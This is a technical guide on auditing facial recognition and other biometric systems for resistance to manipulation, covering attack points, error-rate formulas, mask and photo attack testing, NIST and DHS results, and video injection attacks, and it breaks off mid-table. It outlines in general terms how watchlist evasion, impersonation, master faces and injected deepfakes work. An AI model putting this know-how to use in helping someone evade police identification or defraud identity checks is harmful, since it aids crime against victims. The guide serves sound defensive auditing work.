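# Auditing AI identification and surveillance systems for resistance to manipulation

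## How identification and surveillance systems work, and where they can be manipulated

Biometric systems recognise people from measurable characteristics such as the face, fingerprints, iris or voice. Banks use them to let customers log in, border agencies to check passports, and police forces to look for wanted people in a crowd. Automated video surveillance connects recognition software to cameras in public places, and some products also flag behaviour that their makers class as suspicious. All of these systems have adversaries, such as a wanted man trying to pass a camera unnoticed or a fraudster trying to make a bank's software accept him as a customer. Insiders can also have motives to manipulate a system, since a match on file may become evidence. An audit for resistance to manipulation measures how far such attempts succeed, which ordinary accuracy figures do not.

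### From the camera to the officer

Police live facial recognition has all the parts of an identification and surveillance system. Before a deployment, staff load a watchlist of reference images of people the police are looking for. On the street, one or more cameras cover a zone of recognition, where light, distance and angle are good enough for the software to work.

Facial recognition software first looks for faces in each video frame, and it does not process any face it misses. It then converts each face it finds into a template, a numerical description that it can compare with others. NCC Group's 2017 security white paper, *Matty McMattface*, describes an older form of this step, in which the software locates points on the eyes, nose and mouth and measures the distances between them. Current systems mostly use a neural network instead, which turns the image into a long list of numbers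 that don't correspond to nameable features.

Next the software compares her template with every template on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. If the best score reaches a threshold set in advance, the system raises an alert and shows the matching reference image. At Essex Police, a British force that has used the technique, officers then compare the two faces by eye and approach the person to confirm her identity before they do anything else. If no score reaches the threshold, the system automatically deletes her image and data. The deletion protects passers-by, but it also leaves auditors nothing to examine when the software misses a wanted person.

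### Two tasks and two kinds of attacker

The street system performs identification (1:N), which searches N references to find out who an unknown person is. A phone that unlocks for its owner performs verification (1:1), which checks a claimed identity against one stored reference. Both can run at once, as in NCC Group's example of an airport gate, where software may verify a traveller against her passport photograph while a second process searches for her face on a list of people with outstanding warrants.

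The probe image, which shows the unknown person, can come from live video or from a still that investigators submit from recorded footage. Investigators often want a ranked list of candidates rather than an alert. *Annex 16*, part of the face recognition tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore reports investigative searches with a threshold of zero separately from searches that should return only strong matches.

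An attacker's goal depends on the system's task. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard on attacks made in front of the sensor, distinguishes an impostor, who intends the system to recognise him as someone else, from a concealer, who intends it not to recognise him as anyone enrolled in it. In plainer terms, these attacks are impersonation and evasion. The natural attack is impersonation against a bank login and evasion against a watchlist. *Biometric Vulnerabilities*, a report written for law enforcement, defines a concealer slightly differently, as anyone who avoids a match with his own reference. By that definition, a wanted man whom the system mistakes for a different wanted man has succeeded, although an officer may still stop him.

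Impersonation is also a risk in street surveillance. If a system issues an alert for the wrong person, it can log him as present somewhere he never was, so an impersonator could create such a record by deliberately causing a false match.

### Error rates and the threshold

Testers describe a watchlist system by two rates:

- TPIR, the true positive identification rate, is the number of appearances by people on the watchlist for which the system returns the right person, divided by all appearances by people on the watchlist.
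- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the number of appearances by people not on the watchlist for which the system still returns someone, divided by all appearances by people not on the watchlist.

Measuring both rates requires knowing who each passer-by was. Both rates depend on the threshold T, and FPIR also depends on the watchlist size N, so careful reports state it as FPIR(N, T) rather than as a percentage alone.

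Raising the match threshold reduces false alerts but also causes the system to miss more true matches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a British test of one commercial product, reports an FPIR of 1.2% and a TPIR of 94% at a threshold of 45. At 63, there were no observed false alerts, but TPIR fell to 83%. Because no setting improves both rates, whoever controls the threshold can make the system miss more matches or raise more false alerts without changing the software. NCC Group notes that an administrator can change the threshold after installation in some products, while the manufacturer fixes it in others.

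The effect of watchlist size follows from how most search software works. Suppose the software makes N separate comparisons, and each comparison of two different people wrongly exceeds the threshold with probability FMR, the false match rate. A search produces no false positive only if all N comparisons stay below the threshold. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a technical note of 2022, therefore gives

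FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N ≈ N × FMR,

where the approximation holds as long as the result is small. Multiplying the watchlist by c then multiplies the false alerts by about the same factor:

FPIR(cN, T) ≈ c × FPIR(N, T).

TPIR hardly moves, because the wanted person's own reference image usually still scores highest.

Suppose a police force runs a watchlist of 2,000 images at a threshold where FPIR is 1 in 10,000 and TPIR is 90%. If 30,000 people who are not on the list and ten who are pass the cameras each day, the force should expect 3 false alerts and 9 correct ones, so three in four alerts are right. If the force then loads 20,000 images without changing the threshold, FPIR rises to 1 in 1,000 and the expected false alerts rise to 30 a day. With the same ten listed people passing, there are still 9 correct alerts, so fewer than one in four alerts is right. An FPIR of 1 in 1,000 is realistic,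 since British police guidance suggests keeping it below that level in most operations, according to the National Physical Laboratory.

The linear version of the rule overstates false alerts when the list is very large. With 20 million images it predicts a false alert for every passer-by, while the exact formula gives about 63%. The rule also assumes that the added images resemble the old ones. Because FMR differs between pairs of demographic groups, NIST calculates the FPIR for group i as roughly the sum over all groups j of FMR_ij × n_j, where n_j is the number of people from group j on the list. Adding a thousand young women to a watchlist therefore mostly raises false alerts for passers-by whom the software tends to confuse with young women. A significant minority of search algorithms do not work by N separate comparisons. Some of them hold FPIR constant as the list grows, so an auditor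 has to measure such a product at the list size the police will use.

### The points of attack

Someone can interfere at every step between the camera and the file. *Enhanced Secure Algorithm for Fingerprint Recognition* (2014) lists the classic eight points of attack, from the scanner to the channel that carries the final answer, while the diagram in the ISO/IEC standard has nine. *Security in biometric systems* (2020) groups attacks more simply into those on machines and those on the channels between them. For an audit, it helps to add the people and records at the end of the process and to ask who has access to each point.

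| Point | What an attacker changes | Who can usually reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | What the camera sees: a mask, a photograph, a disguise | Any passer-by or user |
| Data path | The image on its way from the camera to the software | A remote user on his own device; at a fixed camera, an insider or network intruder |
| Model | The software that finds faces and makes templates | The supplier, or whoever trains and updates it |
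| Reference database | Which images stand under which name | Operators; applicants who supply their own photograph |
| Score and threshold | The number, or the value it must reach | Administrators and the supplier |
| Decision | Whether an alert leads to action | The operator or officer |
| Records | What the logs and stored images later show | Operators, administrators, and suppliers with remote access |

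The table describes access in the ordinary sense. A passer-by cannot edit the model but can carry a pattern computed to mislead it, so an attack can enter at the sensor and exploit a weakness two steps later.

The data path's exposure to attack depends heavily on where the system is used. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the captured sample before the software extracts its features. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a first working draft rather than a published standard, says that the attacker needs partial control over the device, which usually means that nobody is supervising it. A customer proving his identity to a bank from his own phone has that control, while someone walking past a police van does not. A product used in both settings therefore needs two different audits, even if the matching software is identical.

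Attacks later in the pipeline don't need to fool the biometric comparison. Adler (2007), in *Biometrics system security*, lists overriding the matcher's decision and replacing templates in the database as ways to bypass a system, and neither requires the attacker to resemble an enrolled person. *Security Vulnerabilities Against Fingerprint Biometric System* (2018) pairs each point of attack with an ordinary computer security defence: encryption on the path from the sensor, signed code for the feature extractor, timestamps against replayed templates, and mutual authentication between the matcher and the module that acts on its score. Most of these defences don't stop an insider with legitimate credentials.

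Each standard covers only part of the pipeline, and some parts are not covered by any of them. The ISO/IEC standard on presentation attacks goes no further than the sensor, and it excludes both tampering with the camera itself and morphing, in which someone enrols with a blended image that matches two people. The injection draft covers only the replaced sample, as does a European specification of 2024 with the same title, *Biometric data injection attack detection*. ISO/IEC's *General principles, requirements and guidance for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2025) covers more biometric weaknesses but excludes requirements on databases and communication channels. A supplier could pass tests under all of these documents without anyone checking whether an administrator can swap a face on the watchlist without being noticed.

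### Why a good error rate does not bound an attacker

An accuracy test reports average results from a sample of ordinary use, in which volunteers behave normally and are compared with strangers at random. Security researchers call the false matches in such a test zero-effort impersonation, because the "impostor" presents his own face. An attacker instead looks for the input that works best and uses it.

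Inuma, Otsuka and Imai (2009), in *Theoretical framework for constructing matching algorithms in biometric authentication systems*, put the difference in exact terms for verification. Their false acceptance rate (FAR) is the average, over all pairs of different people, of the chance that the system accepts one as the other. For any single sample w they then define AR_w, the chance that the system accepts w under a randomly chosen identity. A "wolf" is a sample with an AR_w above the average for real users, and the wolf attack probability (WAP) is the largest value any sample reaches:

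WAP = max over w of AR_w.

The maximum is taken over all possible inputs, including artefacts and synthetic images that no living face would produce. So FAR ≤ WAP for any usable system, meaning one that accepts genuine users at least as often as impostors. The average therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case, but no upper bound.

Suppose that 999 faces out of 1,000 each match one stored template in 100,000, and the remaining face, the wolf, matches one in five. The average match rate is about 1 in 4,800, which may seem low, but an attacker who finds the wolf can get into about one in five accounts. If the wolf is a synthetic image rather than a volunteer's face, the average doesn't include it at all.

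A fixed threshold favours inputs whose distances to the stored templates vary widely. To remedy this, Inuma and colleagues set a separate threshold for each input, strict enough that only a chosen small share δ of templates could match it. They prove that this keeps WAP below δ if the designer knows the exact distribution of distances for every input. In practice, designers have to estimate these distributions, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are. WAP also assumes that the attacker has no biometric sample from the victim. Faces are not secret, and an attacker with a photograph of the victim may do better.

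An attacker can improve the odds of a false match without a special image by choosing the best match from many candidates. *Voice Biometrics Security* (2019) proposes a "worst-case false alarm rate with N impostors" for speaker verification, in which the attacker picks the voice closest to the target from N available voices. When N = 1, this is the ordinary false alarm rate. As with a watchlist, the chance of a false match grows with the number of candidates, but here the attacker does the searching. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, an attacker with 1,000 independent candidates has about a 63% chance that at least one passes. This assumes the attacker can rank candidates as the system would, which an audit should also check.

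Researchers disagree about how bad the worst case gets in practice. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021) deals with master faces, which are computer-generated faces each meant to match many enrolled people. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022) objected that earlier work had used older recognition systems and done little testing across datasets and models. It found that master faces do not generalise well beyond the data and models they were made for. It also argues theoretically that a system that separates identities perfectly could tell apart several orders of magnitude more people than one master face could match. The experimental result seems more important, since perfect separation is an idealisation. That result is reassuring about attackers who must guess which model a system uses, but less so about attackers who have a copy of the model.

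The same gap exists for evasion. Volunteers in the National Physical Laboratory's test were told not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, and according to a footnote, the test did not focus on people who avoid showing their faces. This design is reasonable for an accuracy test, but the TPIR of 89% at threshold 55 was measured on people who were not trying to hide, so it does not estimate the chance of catching someone who is.

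Searching for the worst case is also limited because testers cannot try every input. A successful attack proves that the system is vulnerable, but a failed search shows only that those testers found no attack with the effort they made.

### What an audit claim has to state

A claim such as "the system resists spoofing" has a definite meaning only if it specifies the system version, its settings, the attacker, the effort the attacker is allowed and the measured outcome.

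A claim that a system resists manipulation should state the version and settings tested, because police forces can get these wrong. *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, a March 2026 report in the trade publication Biometric Update, describes a campaign group's complaint that Essex Police had promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" to keep false positives even across demographic groups. That figure came from tests of an algorithm by NEC, which does not supply the system Essex uses, and a threshold has meaning only on the score scale of the algorithm it came from. The claim should also state how much of the system the testers attacked, because an image that gets past the attack detector may still fail to match anyone. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the testing part of the presentation attack standard, as reproduced by nlfnorm.cz, requires reports to specify whether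 the test covered the attack detector alone, the capture subsystem or the full system with its matcher.

An audit needs to describe the attacker's goal, point of access and knowledge. For example, the attacker could be a passer-by who wants to evade the system and knows nothing about the model, or a former employee who has a copy of it. ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024), the proposal behind the injection draft, lists factors for rating the effort an attack takes, including time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product, access to the product and to the victim's biometric characteristics, and the degree of scrutiny under which the attacker works. Two laboratories may honestly report different results for the same product if one has a week to test it and the other has three months.

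An audit should report the number of successes and the number of attempts separately for each kind of attack. An invented example might read, "We tested version 4.2 with a threshold of 55 and a watchlist of 2,000. Testers had no access to the model and were limited to ten working days and printed photographs. They attempted impersonation in 300 presentations and obtained 6 false alerts for the intended person." This is specific enough that a reader can dispute each detail and another laboratory can try to repeat the test.

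## Testing masks, photographs and disguises shown to the camera

ISO/IEC 30107-3 gives laboratories a common method for testing presentation attack detection (PAD), which suppliers usually call liveness detection. PAD software, sometimes with extra sensors, is meant to distinguish a living, undisguised face from a photograph, a screen or a mask. Laboratories count how many attacks it misses and how many genuine users it rejects. The standard does not cover deepfakes inserted into the video feed after the camera.

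### A test from start to finish

A laboratory testing a bank's selfie login, for example, first decides which part of the product to attack and which type of attack to use. In the standard, an attack type includes the object the attacker presents, whether he is an impostor or a concealer, how closely anyone supervises him, and how he interacts with the device.

Next, testers choose the attack species. Masks made in the same way from the same material belong to one species, regardless of whose face they show. No list of species can be complete. ISO/IEC gives the example of fake fingerprints, where age, thickness, moisture and the mixture of materials all affect the detector, so a tester could easily define tens of thousands of species. A proper statistical analysis would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and its results still wouldn't carry over to the next new material. New materials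 also appear in face masks. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025) added nylon masks to the known species and found that detection methods varied significantly in how well they detected them. The choice of species is therefore a judgement about likely attackers, and the test report should give the reasons for it.

The testers then make several instruments of each species, using the features of several people, because instruments made to the same recipe can differ in how well they work. They should also make each instrument well. Poor images generally cause more errors in an ordinary accuracy test, but a good instrument can give the camera a cleaner image than a living face does. ISO/IEC therefore suggests assuming that the attacker always uses the best possible quality, and then rating separately how much effort and expertise that quality takes. Testers may need several rounds of trial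 and improvement to reach it. They should leave those rounds out of the final count, because picking the instruments that happened to do well and counting the same trials again would inflate the attack success rate.

The laboratory also needs to test the detector on genuine users, because a detector that rejected everybody would stop every attack. Under the standard, every good-faith attempt counts as genuine, even if the person has little training or skill. Testing only the laboratory's own engineers would make the product look easier to use than it is.

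During the trials, staff record what each person presented, what the system decided and whether it responded. Live trials are expensive, but recordings often can't replace them. Many detectors use additional sensors whose signals are impractical to store and replay, and even a slight change to the hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. ISO/IEC warns that a tester's experience can dramatically change an attack's success rate, and that laboratories will not necessarily reproduce each other's error rates.

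### The rates for detectors and for whole systems

The laboratory reports the detector's errors as two rates. For each attack species s,

APCER_s = (attacks of species s that the detector classifies as genuine) / (all attacks of species s),

and for genuine users,

BPCER = (genuine presentations that the detector classifies as attacks) / (all genuine presentations).

Most detectors produce a score and compare it with a threshold T. If a higher score means a more likely attack, with genuine scores b_1 to b_N and attack scores p_1 to p_P, then

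BPCER(T) = (1/N) × Σ H(b_i − T),

APCER(T) = 1 − (1/P) × Σ H(p_i − T),

where H is 1 when its argument is zero or more and 0 otherwise. Raising T spares genuine users and lets more attacks through. Two products are therefore comparable only at a common setting, for instance the APCER each reaches when its BPCER is 1%.

Neither rate shows whether the attacker gets into the account, since he must also match the victim. For a complete verification system, the standard has the impostor attack presentation accept rate:

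IAPAR_s = (impostor attacks of species s that the system accepts) / (all impostor attacks of species s).

A supplier can lower IAPAR by making the whole system stricter, at the expense of its customers. The 2023 edition therefore added a relative rate, RIAPAR, which includes the false reject rate (FRR), the share of genuine attempts that the system refuses:

RIAPAR_s = IAPAR_s + FRR, both at the same threshold.

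A system that refuses everyone has an IAPAR of 0% and a RIAPAR of 100%. Because RIAPAR is a sum, it doesn't show the balance between the two errors. A product that accepts 20% of attacks and refuses 2% of customers has the same RIAPAR, 22%, as one that accepts 2% of attacks and refuses 20% of customers, so a buyer needs both error rates.

Identification systems have separate rates for the two kinds of attacker:

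- IAPIR, the impostor attack presentation identification rate, is the share of impostor attacks of one species in which the system returns the identity the attacker was aiming for.
- CAPNIR, the concealer attack presentation non-identification rate, is the share of concealer attacks of one species in which the system does not return the concealer's own identity.

Both have a looser variant for uses where any returned identity matters. Under that variant, an impostor succeeds if the system returns anyone, and a concealer succeeds only if it returns no one. The choice affects watchlist results. If the system mistakes a disguised wanted man for a different wanted man, he has succeeded under the first definition of CAPNIR but failed under the second.

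CAPNIR is the more useful rate for most street surveillance, but it should be compared with how often the system misses people who aren't disguised. The National Physical Laboratory's volunteers were not hiding, yet they went unrecognised in 11% of appearances at a threshold of 55. If a test of caps and sunglasses at that setting gave a CAPNIR of 15%, the disguise would have added perhaps four percentage points. The same 15% would be much worse for a system that misses only 1% of undisguised people, because the disguise would have added perhaps 14 points.

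### Pooled averages and zero successes

Suppose testers present ten types of mask, photograph or disguise to the camera 100 times each. Nine types never get through, and the tenth gets through 60 times. The pooled error rate is 60 in 1,000, or 6%, but an attacker who knows about the tenth type will use it and succeed 60% of the time. Testers could also halve the pooled rate to 3% by adding ten more types that never get through, each presented 100 times.

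ISO/IEC compares two imaginary systems. One detects 90% of attacks overall because it catches every attack from nine of ten attack species and none from the tenth. The other detects 85% of attacks from each species. In a security analysis the first system is worse, since anyone who discovers the tenth species can defeat it every time. The first system is better if something else, such as a guard, keeps attackers from using that species.

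The standard therefore requires testers to rate species separately, and it defines a summary figure that takes the worst species within a given attack potential, meaning the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation:

APCER_AP = max over s of APCER_s.

The highest error rate measured across species can overstate the system's weakness when samples are small. If ten species each have a true error rate of 5% and testers try each one 20 times, it is more likely than not that at least one will show a rate of 15% or more. Testers should repeat the trials on the worst species with fresh instruments before they report its rate as fact.

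Many laboratory reports contain no successful attacks at all. If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If none of 150 trials succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 2%, the upper bound at 95% confidence. With no successes, that bound is about 26% after ten trials and drops below 1% after 299.

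Repeated trials with one mask are not independent, because a mask that fools the detector once will probably do so again. Suppose the 150 trials used ten masks, 15 times each, and each mask either always works or never does. Then the laboratory has only ten independent observations, and its upper bound is 26% instead of 2%. A report should therefore give the number of presentations, instruments and people behind the instruments. The bound still covers only the tested species.

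### NIST's evaluation of 2023

The largest public comparison by attack type is now more than three years old and covers algorithms from early 2023. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023, NIST IR 8491) tested 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers. All were passive, meaning they analyzed an existing image or video without requiring the person to do anything. NIST ran them on its own computers against about 20,000 attack attempts and 21,000 genuine presentations that the developers had not seen.

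The attacks fell into nine types. NIST kept most of them secret to discourage developers from tuning their products to the test, and disclosed only types that several developers' algorithms detected well. All 82 algorithms checked for impersonation, and 27 of them also checked for evasion. The table gives error rates on still images, with each algorithm set to reject 1% of genuine images.

| Attack type | Lowest APCER, impersonation | Lowest APCER, evasion | Tenth-lowest APCER, evasion |
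|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% | 68% |
| Printed or displayed photo | 0% | 0.9% | 51% |
| The same, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% | 83% |
| Protective face mask | not tested | 0% | 51% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% | 55% |
| Undisclosed type 2 | not tested | 12% | 64% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% | 90% |
| Undisclosed type 5 | not tested | 0% | 82% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% | 84% |
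| Undisclosed type 9 | not tested | 5.2% | 41% |

The results in each "lowest" column come from more than one algorithm, because different algorithms did best against different attacks. The last column better shows what a buyer who chose carelessly might have got. Every algorithm did poorly against Type 4 in the evasion task. The best one missed 62% of those attacks, and the one that did best at the stricter setting had to reject 19% of genuine images to hold its misses to 1%.

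Detecting evasion was harder than detecting impersonation, even with the same images. An algorithm from Cyberlink missed 1% of 207 silicone mask images when set to detect impersonation and 60% when set to detect evasion. An auditor therefore can't assume that a product with a good record of detecting impersonation at bank logins will also detect people who disguise themselves to avoid a watchlist match.

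The ordinary images usually showed the edge of the print or tablet and the hands holding it. Zooming in on the photographs to exclude these also raised error rates for all algorithms, sometimes by a lot. This suggests some detectors relied partly on hands and borders, which an attacker can keep out of view.

Some of the zero error rates should be read with the upper bound described above. Ngan and colleagues give the best impersonation result on silicone masks as "0 ± 0", where the second figure comes from resampling the test data many times. Resampling a set that contains no errors always gives no errors, so the "± 0" doesn't reflect the remaining uncertainty. With 207 images, the 95% upper bound is about 1.4%, and it is higher if several images show the same mask.

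NIST's researchers also combined four of the more accurate algorithms by adding their scores. The combination beat the best single algorithm in every impersonation category and in most evasion categories, which indicates that the algorithms missed different attacks.

### The Remote Identity Validation Rally

In 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security held a series of tests called the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) at the Maryland Test Facility, with results published in 2026. Its third track covered attack detection on consumer smartphones. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports on six active systems, which ask the user to do something such as turn her head, and twelve passive ones. According to *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), a supplier's press release,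 real users completed the full capture process on the active systems, while the passive systems processed samples that the testers had already collected.

The organisers measured APCER, BPCER, speed and, for active systems, user satisfaction. They set a threshold and a more demanding goal for each measure. The BPCER threshold was 5%. The APCER threshold must have been at least 3.3%, because a system with that rate met it.

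Eight of the twelve passive systems met the threshold or the goal for genuine users, but only Paravision's met the threshold for attacks. It missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Only two other passive systems came close to the attack threshold. Among the six active systems, three met the threshold or the goal for attacks, and two met the threshold for genuine users. Idemia Public Security's active system met every threshold, missing 3.3% of attacks, rejecting 4.8% of genuine users and taking an average of 23 seconds per transaction. Another active system let no attacks through but rejected 6% of genuine users, narrowly missing the threshold. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* identifies this system as Identy.io's.

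Suppliers described these results in their own favour. Paravision (2026) announced that it had outperformed the best active system in both security and user experience, although Identy.io's active system had a lower APCER. Paravision presumably meant the best active system that met all the thresholds, which was Idemia's. Identy.io put its APCER of zero in the headline. Biometric Update does not give the number of attacks tested or the rate for each attack species, so readers cannot calculate an upper bound on the error rate or identify the worst-case species.

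Trade coverage also disagrees on the results for genuine users. *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three passive systems met the goal, while Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* names Paravision as the only liveness provider to meet it. Readers can check the full results, which Incode, another entrant, says are on the Maryland Test Facility's website. The results identify systems by code, so a buyer has to ask each supplier which code is its own.

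### What a supplier's "level" means

The "Level 1" and "Level 2" passes that suppliers often advertise under ISO/IEC 30107-3 are defined by laboratory testing programmes, not by the standard itself. The best-known programme belongs to iBeta, an American testing company. Its higher levels allow testers more expensive instruments and more preparation, and iBeta decides what counts as a pass.

The standard uses the word "level" for the part of the product that a test covers. A "Level 2" certificate from a laboratory may therefore describe a test of the detector alone, which does not show whether an attack would have matched the victim. The standard specifies how to test and report but sets no pass mark, so a laboratory can follow it faithfully and report that a product failed badly.

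A buyer who sees a level in an advertisement should ask for the laboratory's report and check the species, the number of instruments and presentations, the product version and the BPCER. The BPCER is easy to overlook, but it matters because a supplier could pass an attack test with a very strict setting and then sell the product with a looser one that customers will tolerate.

### When light, phones and procedures change

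That temptation grows if the detector works well only in good conditions. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, measured how often nine commercial passive detectors rejected genuine users when conditions changed, but ran no attacks. In September 2024 they photographed 634 paid volunteers with three smartphone models. Staff guided some captures in office light and others in near darkness, at 0 to 20 lux. In a third procedure, an app took the picture automatically while the volunteer followed on-screen instructions.

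The suppliers had configured their products to reject 1% of genuine users. The researchers compared each product's worst result across the three phones with a benchmark of 3%. Seven of the nine products met the benchmark in office light, four met it with automatic capture, and one met it in low light. One detector made no errors in office light but in low light rejected 66% of volunteers on an iPhone 14, 38% on a Google Pixel 7 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. Non-responses counted as rejections.

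To estimate the typical effect, Howard and colleagues fitted a logistic model that allowed for differences between products and between phones. Low light multiplied the odds of an error by about four, and automatic capture doubled them. For a typical detector with a BPCER of 1.4% in office light, the model predicts 5.4% in low light and 2.8% with automatic capture. The warmer, more frontal lighting in the automatic-capture scenario may have contributed to the doubling. The choice of phone affected errors nearly as much as the choice of supplier.

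These errors affect honest users, but they can also weaken security indirectly. Nearly all users of a bank's app are genuine, so the bank hears about wrongful rejections every day and about missed attacks rarely. The researchers expect some owners to respond by loosening the threshold. The detector then lets more attacks through even in good light, and the APCER in the laboratory's report no longer describes the product in use. An audit should therefore test attacks at the threshold the operator actually uses, in the worst conditions the operator accepts.

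### A camera that watches a crowd

All of these tests used people who were facing a camera and trying to be recorded, or attackers pretending to be such people. Each of NIST's images showed one cooperative person with a neutral expression, roughly in the middle of the frame. A street camera records many people at once, at a distance and in motion, and someone hiding their identity has no reason to face it. Research on masks in those conditions is at an early stage. Ramachandra, Vetrekar and colleagues built the *Moving Mask Presentation Attack (MMPA) database* for what they call a preliminary study of mask attacks by people in motion. The database is open to research and education but not to commercial use.

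A BPCER that is acceptable at a login can also be far too high on a street. In the earlier example, 30,000 unlisted people passed the cameras each day and the watchlist produced 3 false alerts. An attack detector with a BPCER of 1%, which NIST used as its convenience setting, would flag 300 of those people a day. Police could reduce these flags by raising the detector's threshold, but it would then miss more people who are trying to fool the cameras.

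The standard defines a presentation attack by its goal, which is to interfere with the system, and even a better detector could not determine that goal from an image of an ordinary disguise. A surgical mask is an attack when a man wears it to avoid arrest, but not when a woman wears it because she has a cold. NIST's test counted every protective mask as an attack, and two algorithms caught all of them. On a street, the same performance would set off an alarm for everyone wearing a mask. Sunglasses, scarves and hoods in winter present the same problem.

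For a street system it therefore makes more sense to test the whole system and report CAPNIR for each kind of disguise. Volunteers on a test watchlist could walk through the zone of recognition with their faces uncovered, then again in a cap, sunglasses or a scarf, and with their heads down. If, for example, the system missed 22 of 200 uncovered passes and 90 of 200 passes in a cap and sunglasses, CAPNIR for that disguise would be 45%, against a baseline of 11%. Most of the difference would be due to the disguise, because the people, route and threshold would be the same. Testing patterns computed to mislead a particular model takes access or expertise that these tests don't require.

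Testers also have to decide how to score cases where the software finds no face at all. NIST counted any failure to process an image as a detected attack, and Howard and colleagues also treated non-responses as suspicious. This makes sense at a bank, where a customer whose image fails doesn't get in. On a street, someone the software misses keeps walking, so a street test has to count the failure as a successful concealment. The system may keep no record of that person, so the testers need their own record of who walked past and when.

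## Testing images and video inserted behind the camera

A product that detects every mask may still accept a fraudster who bypasses the camera on his own phone or computer and feeds the software a video. Carta (2025) explains in *Injection attack* that attackers prefer this route because good liveness detectors easily catch a deepfake (a synthetic or altered video of a person) played on a screen in front of the camera. The same deepfake inserted as a camera stream keeps nearly all its quality, and there is no screen to detect.

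The inserted video may even be genuine. If a fraudster injects an old recording of his victim, a detector can correctly classify it as a living, undisguised person, and the bank will still let the fraudster in. Biometric Update's *IAD procurement, testing and deployment criteria clarified by expert panel* reports that Filip Stiglic of Innovatrics, a supplier, noted that attackers can inject footage of people filmed without their knowledge. Deepfake detection therefore can't replace injection attack detection (IAD).

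Experts quoted in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* say injection is also easier to repeat at volume than a mask attack. Published figures for how often it happens conflict. That article cites a market report for a total of more than 4 billion attacks by 2028, while Biometric Update's *IAD vendors turn to standards testing as biometric injection attacks grow* cites the same report for just over 300 million in 2028 alone, after growth of about 57% a year. If attacks had always grown at that rate, they would total only about 830 million by the end of 2028.

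### Method and content

CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification that the European standards body CEN published in November 2024, treats the method of insertion and the inserted material separately. ISO/IEC based its April 2025 working draft on the CEN specification, and the definitions and numbers below come from the ISO/IEC draft.

The injection attack method is how an attacker replaces the camera's images. The attacker can make the software accept a false camera, which may be a program or a piece of hardware, or replace the real camera's images before they reach the software. The injection attack instrument is the content the attacker inserts. It can be an unmodified recording, a modified one such as a face swap, or an entirely artificial face. An attack type is one method combined with one kind of content, such as a false camera with deepfakes made by one program.

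Defences also target either the method of insertion or the content inserted. A supplier can counter the method by looking for false cameras and altered phones, or by using cryptography to authenticate the images and protect them in transit. It can counter the content by looking for visible faults in the video or asking the user to do something unpredictable. ISO/IEC recommends both kinds of defence, so that an attacker needs both a working method and convincing content.

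Suppose an app randomly asks users to turn their heads right then left, or left then right. A video prepared for one order works half the time. With 100 equally likely orders, it works 1% of the time, but an attacker with ten tries still has about a 10% chance, so the app also has to limit attempts. An attacker using a live face swap doesn't have to guess, because he performs the requested movement himself while the software changes his face. ISO/IEC expects live swaps to show more faults than prepared videos. But Jake Moore, an adviser at the security firm ESET, argued that blinking and head turns no longer offer meaningful protection, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026* (2026).

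Testers need to try both the insertion method and the inserted content, because a strong defence against the method can hide a weak defence against the content. Under the draft, if the laboratory can't get any method to work in the allotted time, it doesn't have to make any content. The product can then pass with an untested deepfake detector, which would be the only defence left if someone later found a new method that worked. A buyer should ask whether any test content reached the detector. A laboratory could test the detector by switching off the defences against the method for part of the test.

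### An evaluation from start to finish

The product under test is called the target of evaluation. A document called the security target describes the product, what it protects, the threats the test will cover and the functions meant to stop them. The supplier may write this document, which gives it some influence over how its product is tested. To limit that influence, ISO/IEC requires the laboratory to check that the document covers all existing threats, and requires the test to include some methods and content that the document doesn't list.

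The laboratory tests either the attack detector alone or the full system with its matcher. It also chooses one of three levels:

| Level | Methods | Species of content | Work | Attacks the product must withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | None | Supplier's own assessment, or 2–3 person-days at an evaluation centre | Up to 19 points |
| Substantial | At least 2 | At least 10 | 25 person-days | Up to 39 points |
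| High | At least 3 | At least 15 | At least 30 person-days | All practical attacks |

At the Basic level, nobody attacks the product, so the point limit is claimed but not tested. The person-days at the other levels also include writing the security target, making the content and writing the report, so the time left for attacks is less than the figures in the table. The minimum for High is only five person-days more than for Substantial.

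Testers first use the simplest content to find an insertion method that works. For a full system, the content must then get past the attack detector, pass any quality checks and match the victim's reference. An attack that gets through once counts as a discovered vulnerability. If it works again, the laboratory has exploited the vulnerability and then rates the attack by the effort it took.

The rating adds points for discovery, meaning the work of creating the attack, and for exploitation, meaning the work of repeating it under real conditions. Here is an invented example, scored with ISO/IEC's scale:

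| Factor | In this example | Discovery | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 working days to create, 2 to repeat | 6 | 4 |
| Expertise | One expert | 5 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted documents to create, none to repeat | 2 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 2 | 4 |
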